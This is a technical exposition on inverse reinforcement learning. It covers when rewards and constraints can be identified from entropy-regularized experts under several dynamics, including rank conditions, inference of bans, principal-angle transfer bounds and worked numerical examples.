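The researchers generated 100 random problems with five actions each, and all of them passed. In the grid, the reward depended on the action as well as the cell, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. The learner recovered the reward up to a constant, both from two levels of noise and from two discount factors with the noise held fixed.

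In the investment model, a firm chooses how much to invest given its capital and a productivity shock it cannot influence. A rank of 552 leaves 800 − 552 = 248 directions free. The shock directly accounts for 20 of these, one for each of its possible values. Another 19 come from potentials that depend only on capital, which evolves the same way in both environments. So two environments can differ and still be uninformative about the parts of the problem they share.

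The learner could still predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment, where the shock size was 0.6, because the transfer condition held. It also recovered the exact reward when the candidate rewards were limited to weighted sums of output, capital after depreciation, and investment. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1.

A windy version of the grid shows how more experts help when the reward cannot be fully identified. The wind pushes the agent an extra step in one of four directions, chosen at random with odds that differ between experts. Adding experts, up to the fourth, narrowed the set of possible rewards, but a fifth did not narrow it further. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the optimal policy for new wind odds. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions. This seems plausible, since any set of odds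 can be written as a weighted sum of four independent sets.

### Adding a known constraint

None of these multi-expert results includes constraints, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour left the case of several constrained experts to future work. The rest of this section is a deduction from their Theorem 4.5, which describes the rewards consistent with one constrained expert. It assumes entropy regularization, a cost Ψ that the learner knows and all the experts share, and, in each environment, some policy that satisfies the constraint strictly. The experts' thresholds may differ.

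If the constraint is slack for an expert, the consistent rewards are r + U as before. If it binds with multiplier ξ, they are

r + U + tΨ, for any t ≥ −ξ.

The lower limit is −ξ because the learner can replace the true multiplier in the reward formula with any non-negative number.

If the constraint binds for every expert, then r + δΨ explains all of them for every δ ≥ 0, however many dynamics the learner has seen. Additional experts can still raise the lower bound on δ, which is minus the smallest of the experts' multipliers.

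For example, suppose both stay/switch experts start in either state with equal probability and may press "switch" at most 36.7% of the time. The limit binds in both machines, with a multiplier of 0.5 in the original and about 0.61 in the swapped one. The leftover equation from earlier now determines the difference between the multipliers, 0.11, but not their levels. The learner can conclude only that the experts' own dislike of pressing "switch" is at most 0.5 per press. The experts are in fact indifferent to pressing it, but the learner can't rule out that they enjoy it a great deal.

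Seeing one expert for whom the constraint is slack can resolve this. With k known constraints, let Ψ be the matrix of their costs. If all of them are slack for one of two experts, a sufficient condition for identifying the reward up to a constant is

rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁, Ψ] = 2n − 1 + k.

To prove this, suppose a reward change is consistent with both experts. For the expert whose constraints are slack, the change is a shaping term. For the other, it is a shaping term plus a combination of costs. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that the combination of costs lies in U₀ + U₁, so it must be zero by the rank condition. The change is therefore a shaping term in both environments, which makes it a constant. The same argument works when both experts have binding constraints, as long as each constraint is slack for at least one of them.

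If we raise the limit in the example's swapped machine to 60%, above the roughly 51% that the expert would use anyway, the rank is 4 = 2 × 2 − 1 + 1, so the condition holds. The log-odds of pressing "stay", summed over the two states, are 1.07 − 0.07 = 1 for the constrained expert and 0 for the other. A multiplier of ξ adds ξ to the log-odds in each state, so 2ξ = 1 and ξ = 0.5. The learner therefore recovers the reward up to a constant.

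Adding a constraint can also make a pair that passed the condition fail it. Suppose the constraint limits time spent in state 1 and binds only in the original machine. The constraint's cost, (1, 1, 0, 0), already lies in U₀ + U₁, so the rank stays at 3. Adding (3, 1, −3, −1) to the reward then leaves both experts' policies unchanged. In the swapped machine this change is only shaping. In the original machine it is shaping plus 8 times the cost, which a change in the limit's multiplier offsets.

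With only two actions per state, the matrix has 2n rows, so its rank is at most 2n and the condition can hold for at most one constraint. With more constraints, the learner needs more actions or more experts. If it can find two experts for whom every constraint is slack and whose dynamics pass the original test, it can identify the reward from those two alone.

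## When the constraint is unknown as well

So far, the learner has known which costs the expert has to limit, but an outside observer often doesn't. Someone who sees a delivery driver avoid a street may not know whether the driver dislikes it or the company limits how often its vans use it. The learner then has to infer a triple (r, Ψ, b) of reward, cost and threshold.

### Equivalent triples

A triple of reward, cost and threshold explains an expert if the expert's policy is optimal for the constrained problem the triple defines. Two triples are equivalent under given dynamics if they have the same optimal policy. Demonstrations from an environment with those dynamics cannot distinguish equivalent triples, however many are observed.

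Theorem 4.5 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour takes the cost and threshold as given, but we can also read it as a condition on all three. Suppose that an entropy-regularized expert has policy π and that some policy satisfies the limit strictly. Then a triple explains the expert exactly when the expert respects the limit and

r = β log π + (a shaping term) + ξΨ for some ξ ≥ 0,

where ξ must be zero if the limit is slack.

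Some equivalent triples differ only in how they express the same limit. Multiplying Ψ and b by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to both, leaves the limit unchanged. Adding a shaping term with potential η to Ψ raises every policy's average cost by (1−γ)E[η(s₀)], so raising b by the same amount preserves the limit, but only under the current dynamics. The serious ambiguity comes from the last term of the formula, which lets the learner trade reward against cost.

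### Every reward fits

With one expert and no restriction on the cost, every reward belongs to some triple that explains the expert. This is a deduction from Theorem 4.5, not a published result. Take any reward r′ and set

Ψ′ = r′ − β log π and b′ = Ψ′·μᴱ,

so that the threshold is the expert's own average cost. Then r′ = β log π + Ψ′, which is the formula above with no shaping and a multiplier of 1. (If Ψ′ is itself a shaping term, r′ explains the expert without any limit. Otherwise some policy satisfies the limit strictly, as the theorem requires.)

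We can also check directly that no permitted policy does better than the expert. The regularized return of an agent with reward r′ and occupancy measure μ is the sum of two terms, Ψ′·μ and β log π·μ − f(μ). The limit keeps the first term at or below b′, and the expert reaches b′ exactly. The second term is −β times the average relative entropy between the agent's policy and the expert's, so it is zero for the expert and negative for any other policy.

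In the stay/switch machine with equally likely starting states, the unconstrained expert likes state 1 and spends about 56% of its time there. Suppose a learner instead guesses that the expert dislikes state 1, with a reward of −1 per step there. The construction gives costs of −0.53 for "stay" and −0.03 for "switch" in state 1, costs of 0.97 and 0.47 for the same actions in state 2, and a threshold of 0.10. Up to shaping, this is a cost of −2 for each step in state 1, so the constraint requires the agent to spend at least 56% of its time there. An agent that dislikes state 1 but must satisfy this constraint behaves exactly like the unconstrained expert.

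When the constraint is also unknown, adding experts may narrow down the reward only slightly. Suppose several experts share the reward r, have no binding constraint, and work under different dynamics. For any other reward r′, their policies are also optimal under r′ with cost r′ − r, as long as each expert's threshold equals its own average cost. If the experts must share one threshold, this still holds whenever r′ − r has the same average under every expert, which adds one linear equation for each expert after the first. With 100 states, 4 actions, and ten experts, r′ could still differ from r in at least 391 of 400 independent directions. In the previous section, two experts were usually enough to recover the reward up to a constant, but that result relied on knowing that there was no hidden constraint.

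The learner therefore has to restrict the costs it considers. Requiring them to be non-negative doesn't help, because adding a large enough constant to Ψ and b makes any cost non-negative. Requiring both the reward and the cost to depend only on the state doesn't help much either, since a change in one can still offset a change in the other.

It helps if the reward and the cost are weighted sums of different sets of features. The learner can then run the rank test of Proposition 4.14 with the cost features in place of the known costs. If the test passes, all triples that explain the expert have the same reward, and the same product ξΨ up to shaping.

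The earlier stay/switch example with a limit on pressing "switch" passes, so the learner doesn't need to be told that the limit exists. But an expert with no limit and a reward penalty of 0.5 for switching would behave the same way. The learner attributes the 0.5 to a constraint only because it assumes that experts have no preference about switching.

### When the learner knows the reward

Most published methods avoid the problem by giving the learner the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says this is done to guarantee identifiability, since different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Malik and colleagues, assumes that only the constraints of the decision problem are unknown. Most later work keeps this assumption, including *Confidence Aware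 Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), by Papadopoulos and Vouros.

If the learner knows r, rearranging the formula gives

ξΨ = r − β log π + (a shaping term).

So the learner can recover the total penalty that the constraint puts on each state-action pair, up to shaping, but not the cost and the multiplier separately. In the capped two-action example, the second action's penalty is about 0.90 higher than the first's. This difference could come from a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.75, or from a cost of 0.90 with a multiplier of 1 and a threshold of about 0.68.

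These are the same limit in different units, so the learner can pick any of them. Other ambiguities matter more. If the expert meets two limits with equality, the learner can recover only the sum of their penalties, not how much each contributes. Slack limits don't affect the expert's behavior, so the learner can't detect them. The shaping term may also matter once the dynamics change.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth) uses the same fact to simplify the algorithms. Earlier methods adjusted the cost, the multiplier and the policy in nested loops. The paper's Theorem 4.1 shows that the multiplier is redundant if the class of costs is closed under multiplication by non-negative numbers, because the learner can scale the cost instead. If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, ordinary inverse reinforcement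 learning solves the constraint problem, with the known reward subtracted at the end. The theorem doesn't use entropy, and it doesn't cover methods that represent the constraint as a yes/no classifier, because a classifier's output has a fixed range and can't absorb the multiplier. In the paper's benchmarks, the simpler method performed at least as well as the nested ones.

Entropy regularization lets the learner recover the penalty on an action exactly. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an expert without entropy regularization and describes all the corrections to the known reward that would make such an expert optimal. A correction has to make every action the expert uses equally good, but it only has to make the unused ones no better. If the expert could gain 2 by taking an action but never takes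 it, the learner can conclude only that the penalty is at least 2. The paper also describes the possible costs. This description requires an extra cost on unused actions that would have earned more than the expert's, and rules out an extra cost on unused actions that would not. The second condition works like a preference for small constraints, because an expert would ignore an unrewarding action whether or not it had a cost.

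Fewer papers in this literature study limits on a discounted average, the kind of constraint considered here, than outright bans. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) claims to give the first method for recovering such limits. It assumes a known reward and a single constraint, and leaves entropy regularization and multiple experts to future work.

### Outright bans

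We can write a ban as a cost of 1 on each forbidden state-action pair, with a threshold of zero. An expert that obeys the ban never takes the forbidden actions, so log π is undefined there and the reward formula cannot be used. Theorem 4.5 does not apply either, because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero.

The learner can delete the forbidden state-action pairs and treat the rest as an unconstrained problem. An entropy-regularized expert takes every allowed action with positive probability, so the learner recovers the reward on the remaining pairs up to shaping. It learns nothing about the reward on the deleted pairs.

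A learner who knows the policy exactly can identify the banned state-action pairs without knowing the reward, because entropy regularization gives every allowed action a positive probability, however large its finite penalty. By contrast, a limit on an average can produce exactly the same policy as a preference in the reward.

A learner that has recorded trajectories instead of exact action probabilities must decide whether an action that never occurs is forbidden or merely unattractive. Knowing the reward helps it decide. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses a maximum-entropy model in which, for deterministic problems, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A constraint removes the trajectories that violate it and raises the probability of all the others.

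For example, suppose three routes have equal rewards and none of ten recorded trips uses route C. Banning C raises the probability of each trip from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes the full set of ten about 58 times as likely. If C's reward is instead 5 lower than the others (with β = 1), the expert would hardly ever use it even if it were allowed, so banning it makes the set only about 3% more likely. A learner who doesn't know the reward can't tell these two cases apart.

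The example also shows why these methods look for the smallest set of bans that explains the data well. Each ban on unobserved behavior raises the likelihood a little, so a learner that only maximized likelihood would forbid everything it had not seen. Scobee and Sastry add the most informative bans one at a time. Malik and colleagues build on the same likelihood, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds an entropy bonus with strength β to a known reward. Yue and colleagues report that most algorithms in the field rely on some version of maximum entropy.

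*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) does not require entropy regularization. It assumes that the demonstrator minimizes a known task cost under known dynamics, so any lower-cost trajectory must be unsafe, or the demonstrator would have chosen it. The method samples such trajectories and finds an unsafe set consistent with both the safe demonstrations and the unsafe samples. It is guaranteed to recover part of the true unsafe set, but states that no lower-cost trajectory passes through may remain undetermined.

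Even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't always reveal exactly what is forbidden. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who must not hit a tree. The driver avoids the tree and every combination of position and speed from which the car can no longer stop or turn in time. Control theorists call the set of these states, including the tree, the backward reachable tube. Lemma 4.1 shows that forbidding only the tree leads to the same optimal policies as forbidding the whole tube, so the two bans are equivalent in the terms used above.

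Their Theorem 4.2 shows that a standard method finds the tube rather than the tree. The method first trains an entropy-regularized agent on the known reward without the ban, and this agent visits every state. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the expert's. This score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, and the proof equates these states with the tube.

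That last step assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube, which entropy alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose someone who starts in a room can stay safe forever, but the only way in is through a forbidden doorway. The expert never enters the room, so the classifier wrongly marks it as unsafe. The theorem therefore also requires every safe state to be reachable by a safe route.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version could steer and change speed quickly, and the other only slowly. They trained experts on about 200 pairs of start and goal positions and compared the learned constraint with a numerical solution for the tube. The learned constraint looked similar to the numerical solution for both cars, and the unsafe region was larger for the less responsive car. The researchers attribute the remaining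 errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited.

Since the tube depends on the car's dynamics, demonstrations from cars with different dynamics could narrow down which states are banned. Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, inferring a constraint for each car and keeping only the states that all of them mark as unsafe. This method would remove a state just in front of the tree only if at least one of the cars could still avoid the tree from there.

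### Telling a cap from a penalty

Data from several dynamics can also help identify a limit on an average, if the learner restricts which cost functions it considers. In one example, a start state has two actions, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1. Action 1 gives no reward and leads to a safe state. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 and leads to a hazard state with probability p, and otherwise to the safe state. Both the safe and hazard states are absorbing and give no reward. The constraint limits the discounted share of time in the hazard state to 0.125.

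If the agent takes action 2 with probability π₂, it spends a share 0.5 × p × π₂ of its time in the hazard state, so the cap requires p × π₂ ≤ 0.25. Without the cap, π₂ would be e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88 for every p. The cap binds at p = 1 and p = 0.5 but is slack at p = 0.25.

Now suppose that a learner tries to explain the experts without a constraint, using a fixed penalty for the hazard state. Let V(safe) and V(hazard) be the values of the two final states. They don't depend on p, because the agent never leaves these states. The log-odds of action 2 are then

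(pay for action 2 − pay for action 1) − γp(V(safe) − V(hazard)),

which is a straight line in p. Two experts are enough to fit the line, and the experts at p = 1 and p = 0.5 give a pay of 1.10 for action 2 and a cost of 2.20 per step in the hazard state. The table compares this reward's predictions with what the experts do.

| p | Expert's probability of action 2 | Log-odds | Share of time in hazard | Penalty reward's prediction |
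|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.110 | 0.63 |

The third expert takes action 2 far more often than the penalty reward predicts. No other fixed reward fits all three experts either, because every fixed reward gives a straight line and the three points don't lie on one. With the cap, the log-odds stay at 2 until p reaches about 0.28 and then follow the curve −log(4p − 1).

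A penalty keeps the same weight when the dynamics change, while a constraint's multiplier adjusts to them. Here the multiplier is about 3.10 at p = 1, 4 at p = 0.5, and zero at p = 0.25. If all three experts had worked at values of p below 0.28, the cap would have been slack for all of them, and the learner would have had no evidence of it.

The test assumes that the experts share both the reward and β. If the third expert had a β of about 0.27, the penalty reward would fit that expert too. The learner also needs a reason to suspect a cap on hazard time. One reason is that two experts in the table spend exactly the same share of their time in the hazard state despite being in different environments, which a fixed penalty would produce only by coincidence.

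Ruling out the penalty doesn't by itself recover the reward. Suppose the learner assumes a shared cap on hazard time and allows that the expert may also dislike the hazard state by h per step. The third expert spends less time there than the other two, so the cap must be slack for it, and its log-odds of 2 must equal the reward for action 2 minus 0.25h. The true values, a reward of 2 with h = 0, satisfy this equation, but so does a reward of 3 with h = 4, which also reproduces the behaviour of all three experts under the same cap. A fourth expert at p = 0.1 would distinguish the two, because it would take action 2 with probability 0.88 under the true reward and 0.93 under the alternative.

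### Inferring both at once

No published theorem seems to establish when a learner can recover both the reward and the constraint from entropy-regularized experts, although methods for the joint problem exist. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call this problem "relatively unexplored" and warn that combining two ill-posed problems makes the ambiguity considerably worse.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits the expert's overall reward into a task reward and a remainder, which it treats as a soft constraint, and presents this split as a solution to the ill-posedness. But by the deduction above, one expert's behaviour determines at most the sum of the two parts, so the division between them must come from the method's other assumptions.

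*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) has better prospects in theory because it assumes outright bans. Groups of experts have different preferences but obey the same bans. The method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups while learning each group's reward by maximum entropy. If the policies were known exactly, preferences would change how often each group takes an action, but only bans would reduce its probability to zero. With finitely many demonstrations, an action that every group dislikes could still look forbidden.

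A learner that only needs to behave safely can do so without identifying the reward or the constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses demonstrations of different tasks under the same constraints. According to *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), this approach treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. When the constraints limit average cost, these mixtures are safe because average cost is linear in the occupancy measure. If all demonstrators share the same dynamics and stay within a limit, any mixture of their behaviours also stays within it, whatever the cost and threshold are.

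In the hazard example with p = 1, suppose one demonstrator takes action 2 with probability 0.25 and another, with a different task, almost never takes it. The learner can then safely choose nearly any probability up to 0.25, which is almost the whole range the cap allows. If the first demonstrator had also had little reason to take action 2, the learner would have had to stay well below the cap without knowing that higher probabilities were safe.

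## Two experts known only from demonstrations

In practice, a learner has to estimate the experts' policies from a finite number of recorded trajectories, so it can at best find a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal. The rank condition from the previous section does not cover this case. When two experts satisfy it, only the true reward plus a constant explains both policies exactly, but a completely different reward may explain them almost exactly. The singular-value check of Rolland and colleagues doesn't help either, because it allows for errors in the dynamics but requires the exact policies.

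Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how different the two experts' environments are. For experts without constraints, they use this angle to bound the loss in any new environment.

### A pair that passes the test and still misleads

Their Example 3.3 has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0, and is equally likely to start in either state. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the entropy strength β is 1.

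In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount p. The first expert's actions have no effect, so it chooses at random. The second expert has a slight reason to avoid action 0 in state 0 and otherwise also chooses at random.

Suppose the learner recovers the true reward with its sign flipped, so that each step in state 1 has reward −1. This reward explains the first expert perfectly, as would any other reward that depends only on the state. It also nearly explains the second expert if p is small. The values in the table follow from the soft Bellman equation, and the losses are discounted averages.

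| p | Rank condition | Second expert's probability of action 1 in state 0 | Same under the negated reward | Second expert's loss under the negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Holds | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | Holds | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.0013 |
| 0.75 | Holds | 0.714 | 0.233 | 0.18 |

The rank condition holds for every positive p, because one 3 × 3 submatrix has determinant pγ(1−γ). If the policies were known exactly, p = 0.01 would therefore be enough to rule out the negated reward. But a learner that has only recorded choices must distinguish a probability of 50.2% from one of 49.8%. After about 49,000 recorded choices in state 0, the standard error is still as large as the expert's departure from 50%.

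The mistake matters in a third environment, where state 1 is absorbing and the agent decides in state 0 whether to stay (action 0) or move to state 1 for good (action 1). An agent with the true reward moves with probability 0.79 at each step. An agent with the negated reward moves with probability 0.04, and loses 4.81 in total discounted return. As a discounted average, the measure used in the earlier sections, this is 0.48 out of a best possible 1.62. (The printed formula for this environment puts the choice in state 1 instead. That version gives a loss of only about 1.14 in total return, so the formula probably has a misprinted index.)

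As p shrinks, the evidence against the negated reward weakens, but the loss that reward can cause in the third environment stays the same.

The example shows a possible failure rather than the usual behaviour of a sensible learner. A learner that preferred small rewards might pick zero everywhere, which fits both experts even better than the negated reward when p is small. Its agent would choose at random in the third environment and lose only about 0.018. But nothing in the data supports this choice, and in another problem a preference for small rewards could lead to a large loss.

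### What the learner has to achieve

A learner with finite data cannot be expected to reach exact agreement, so the definition of ε-transferability in the first section allows an error margin ε. The same ε must work for every environment in the set, and ε = 0 gives exact transfer, the standard used for known policies. The negated reward above is ε-transferable to the third environment only if ε is at least 0.48.

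The learner controls the experts' loss under the recovered reward in their own environments, denoted ε̂. The goal is to limit the loss under the true reward when an agent trained on the recovered reward acts in a different environment. A transfer theorem has to relate these two losses, which can be far apart. In the example with p = 0.01, the first is at most 0.00001 and the second is 0.48.

### Principal angles

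The connection depends on how the experts' shaping subspaces lie relative to each other. In the example, each subspace contains the constants and one more direction, and for small p these extra directions almost coincide. The negated reward lies in the first expert's set of consistent rewards and very close to the second's, though it is far from the true reward.

Principal angles measure how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until no directions are left. For two planes that cross in a line, the first angle is zero because both planes contain the line, and the second is the angle at which the planes cross.

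The first angle between two shaping subspaces is always zero, since both contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is positive exactly when they share nothing else, which is the rank condition. The size of θ₂ measures the margin by which the pair satisfies that condition. In the example, θ₂ is about 0.4 degrees at p = 0.01, 4 degrees at p = 0.1, and 36 degrees at p = 0.75.

The angle can be small even when the transition probabilities are very different. In the example at p = 0, the chance of going to state 0 is 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, but both shaping subspaces consist of all state-only rewards, so every angle is zero. The angle depends on whether the actions have different effects, which a learner could easily misjudge by comparing the two transition tables.

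To compute the angles, the learner finds an orthonormal basis for each shaping subspace, multiplies the transpose of one basis matrix by the other, and takes the singular values of the product, which are the cosines of the angles. If it has only estimated the dynamics, the error in the sine of each angle is at most

γ/(1−γ) · √(n/k) · (the sum of the two estimation errors),

where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and the estimation errors are spectral norms of the differences between the true and estimated transition matrices.

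### Turning losses into distances

Lemma 3.6 relates the loss from using the wrong reward to the distance between the two rewards, r and r′. This distance has to ignore shaping, so let d be the length of the part of r − r′ perpendicular to the shaping subspace. In the example, the distance between the true and negated rewards is 2 if only constants are ignored, but d is 0 in the first environment, 0.013 in the second (at p = 0.01), and 1.51 in the third.

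Let L be the loss under r′ from using the policy that is optimal for r. The lemma states that

(σ/2) d² ≤ L ≤ d²/(2η),

where η and σ are positive constants that depend on the problem.

The first step of the proof is to rewrite the loss. Let μ and μ′ be the optimal occupancy measures for r and r′. By definition,

L = r′·(μ′ − μ) − f(μ′) + f(μ).

The section on unconstrained experts showed that r′ equals ∇f(μ′) plus a shaping term when the regularizer is steep. The shaping term earns the same under μ and μ′, so it drops out and leaves

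L = f(μ) − f(μ′) − ∇f(μ′)·(μ − μ′).

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of f at μ above its tangent plane at μ′. For entropy, it equals β times the average relative entropy between the two policies, with each state weighted by the time the first policy spends there. We can use this to check the losses in the last column of the table. At p = 0.1, the second expert spends 0.287 of its time in state 0, where the relative entropy is 0.0044, which gives a loss of 0.0013.

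The upper half of the lemma needs strong convexity, which means that f lies above each of its tangent planes by at least (η/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. The following argument is shorter than the one in the paper, which uses convex duality. Let L′ be the loss in the opposite direction, from using the policy for r′ under r. When we add L and L′, the regularizer terms cancel:

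L + L′ = (r′ − r)·(μ′ − μ).

Only the part of r′ − r perpendicular to the shaping subspace contributes, so the right side is at most dx, where x is the distance between μ and μ′. L′ is at least (η/2)x² by strong convexity, so L is at most dx − (η/2)x². This is at most d²/(2η) for every x.

The lower half is harder to get because it requires any difference between rewards, other than shaping, to change behaviour by a definite amount. The regularizer has to be steep, for the reason given in the section on unconstrained experts. Every policy also has to spend at least a minimum share of time, ν_min, in every state, since an expert that never visits a state gives no information about the reward there. A starting distribution that covers all states is enough to guarantee this. The rewards in the learner's class have to be bounded to keep action probabilities away from zero, where entropy becomes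 infinitely steep.

A single state with two actions and β = 1 shows how weak the lower half can be. If one reward has a gap of 0 between the actions and the other has a gap of 2, an agent trained on the first loses 0.43 under the second. With gaps of 10 and 12, the distance between the rewards is the same, but the loss is only 0.00005, because an agent trained on either reward takes the worse action less than once in 20,000 choices. For a class that contains these last two rewards, σ can be at most 0.00005.

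Part of the lemma still holds if the regularizer isn't steep. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the loss is at most 2d for any regularizer. So a reward close to the true one still performs well, but the learner can no longer conclude that a reward is close just because it explains the experts.

### The bound for two experts

Theorem 3.10 combines the two halves. If both experts have suboptimality at most ε̂ under the recovered reward and θ₂ is positive, then the recovered reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

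ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The proof first bounds the error in each expert's own environment. By the lower half of the lemma, the recovered reward is within w = √(2ε̂/σ) of the true reward, modulo that expert's shaping. The next step is to combine the two experts' bounds into one bound on the distance modulo constants.

If we remove the constants and draw the simplest case in a plane, the rewards consistent with each expert form a line, and the two lines cross at the true reward at an angle θ₂. The recovered reward lies within w of both lines, so it is in the diamond where two strips of half-width w overlap. When θ₂ is small, this diamond is long and thin. Its farthest corners are w/sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward.

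The same bound holds in higher dimensions. The paper proves it by solving a maximization problem, but the triangle inequality for angles also works. Let e be the difference between the two rewards with its constant part removed. Project e onto each expert's shaping subspace. The two projections are at least θ₂ apart, so e has to make an angle of at least θ₂/2 with one of them. Its distance from that subspace is then at least sin(θ₂/2) times its length, and we know that this distance is at most w. (If one of the projections is zero, e is no longer than w to begin with.)

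The last step moves to the new environment, whose shaping subspace also contains the constants, so ignoring shaping cannot increase the distance. The lemma's upper bound then converts the distance into a loss, and squaring w/sin(θ₂/2) and dividing by 2η gives the formula in the theorem.

With exact policies, ε̂ is zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier result that a pair satisfying the rank condition transfers to all dynamics. When the policies are estimated from data, ε̂ is small but positive, and the angle determines how much it grows.

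### The angle for the stay/switch machines

The previous section used two stay/switch machines, the original and one whose buttons have swapped effects, with γ = 0.5. For each machine, take the potential that is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. With the pairs in the same order as before, the shaping vectors are

(0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5) and (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5).

Both are perpendicular to the constants, so the angle between them is θ₂. Their inner product is 3 and each has squared length 5, so the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is about 53 degrees. Since sin²(θ₂/2) = (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2, the angle multiplies the error by 1/0.2 = 5, before the other constant factors. The smallest possible multiplier for any pair is 2, which occurs at a right angle.

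The table compares this with pairs where the second machine is a copy of the original, except that its buttons sometimes have the wrong effect. All three pairs satisfy the rank condition.

| Second machine | Second principal angle | Factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons faulty 1% of the time | 0.46° | 62,000 |
| Buttons faulty 10% of the time | 4.8° | 580 |
| Buttons swapped | 53° | 5 |

To get the same guarantee, a learner using the 1% machine has to make ε̂ about 12,000 times smaller than a learner using the swapped machine.

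The theorem extends to more than two experts by using the pair with the largest second angle. This ignores what the experts reveal jointly, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge. The three-state example in the previous section shows how much the pairwise version can miss. There, experts with any two discount factors left a direction free, so every pairwise angle was zero and the bound would be infinite, while three discount factors together identified the reward. (That example varies the discount factor and not the dynamics, but the geometry is the same.)

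### How large the other constants are

Corollary 3.13 works out η and σ for two regularizers. Let R be the largest absolute reward in the learner's class, D the largest distance between two rewards in it, and h = 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. If β is less than D, then for Shannon entropy

ε = ε̂ · 2h²Dnk^(2+h) exp(2Rh/β) / (βν_min² sin²(θ₂/2)).

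The second regularizer uses Tsallis entropy of order 1/2, which replaces the logarithm with a square root: the penalty in each state is −2β(Σₐ √π(a|s) − 1). Unlike the sparse Tsallis entropy mentioned earlier, this one is steep. It gives

ε = ε̂ · 4√2 h⁵Dnk²(2R/β + 3√k)³ / (βν_min² sin²(θ₂/2)).

The factor exp(2Rh/β) in the first formula comes from actions that the expert hardly ever takes. Over an effective horizon of h steps, the rewards alone can make one action better than another by up to about 2Rh. Under Shannon entropy, the odds against the worse action are the exponential of this advantage divided by β, so lowering β has the same effect as scaling up the rewards. An error in the reward for such an action has almost no effect on the expert's behaviour, as in the single-state example with gaps of 10 and 12. The demonstrations therefore give little information about how bad the action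 is, and σ is exponentially small.

Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential because the probability of a bad action falls only as the inverse square of its disadvantage. With a gap of 10 and β = 1, the expert takes the worse action with probability 0.008, compared with 0.00005 under Shannon entropy. That action might have much better consequences in the new environment, and a learner who has seen it 80 times in 10,000 choices is better prepared for this than one who may never have seen it.

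Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that a transferable reward is easier to recover under Tsallis entropy. Their formulas support this only when the horizon is long or β is small. Take two states, two actions, β = 1 and all rewards between −1 and 1, so that R = 1 and D = 4. Leaving out ν_min and the angle, which enter both formulas in the same way, the factors are:

| γ | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy |
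|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁶ |
| 0.9 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁹ |

At γ = 0.5, the factor for Shannon entropy is 25 times smaller. The learner usually can't choose the regularizer, though, because it describes how the expert behaves. Choosing is possible only if the expert is itself a trained agent.

These factors are very large even for tiny problems. In the original and swapped stay/switch machines, an agent that is equally likely to start in each state spends at least a quarter of its discounted time in each, so ν_min is 0.25. Dividing 5.6 × 10⁴ by ν_min² and multiplying by 5 for the angle gives about 4.5 million. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 in every new environment, the learner would need a reward under which both experts are optimal to within about two billionths.

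The actual loss can be far smaller. Suppose the learner in this example recovers a reward of 0.9 for state 1 instead of 1. Each expert is then suboptimal by about 0.0003 under the recovered reward. If someone trains an agent on this reward in the machine whose buttons are faulty 10% of the time, the agent loses about 0.0002 under the true reward. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is below about 1,300, although no policy in this problem can lose more than about 2.7.

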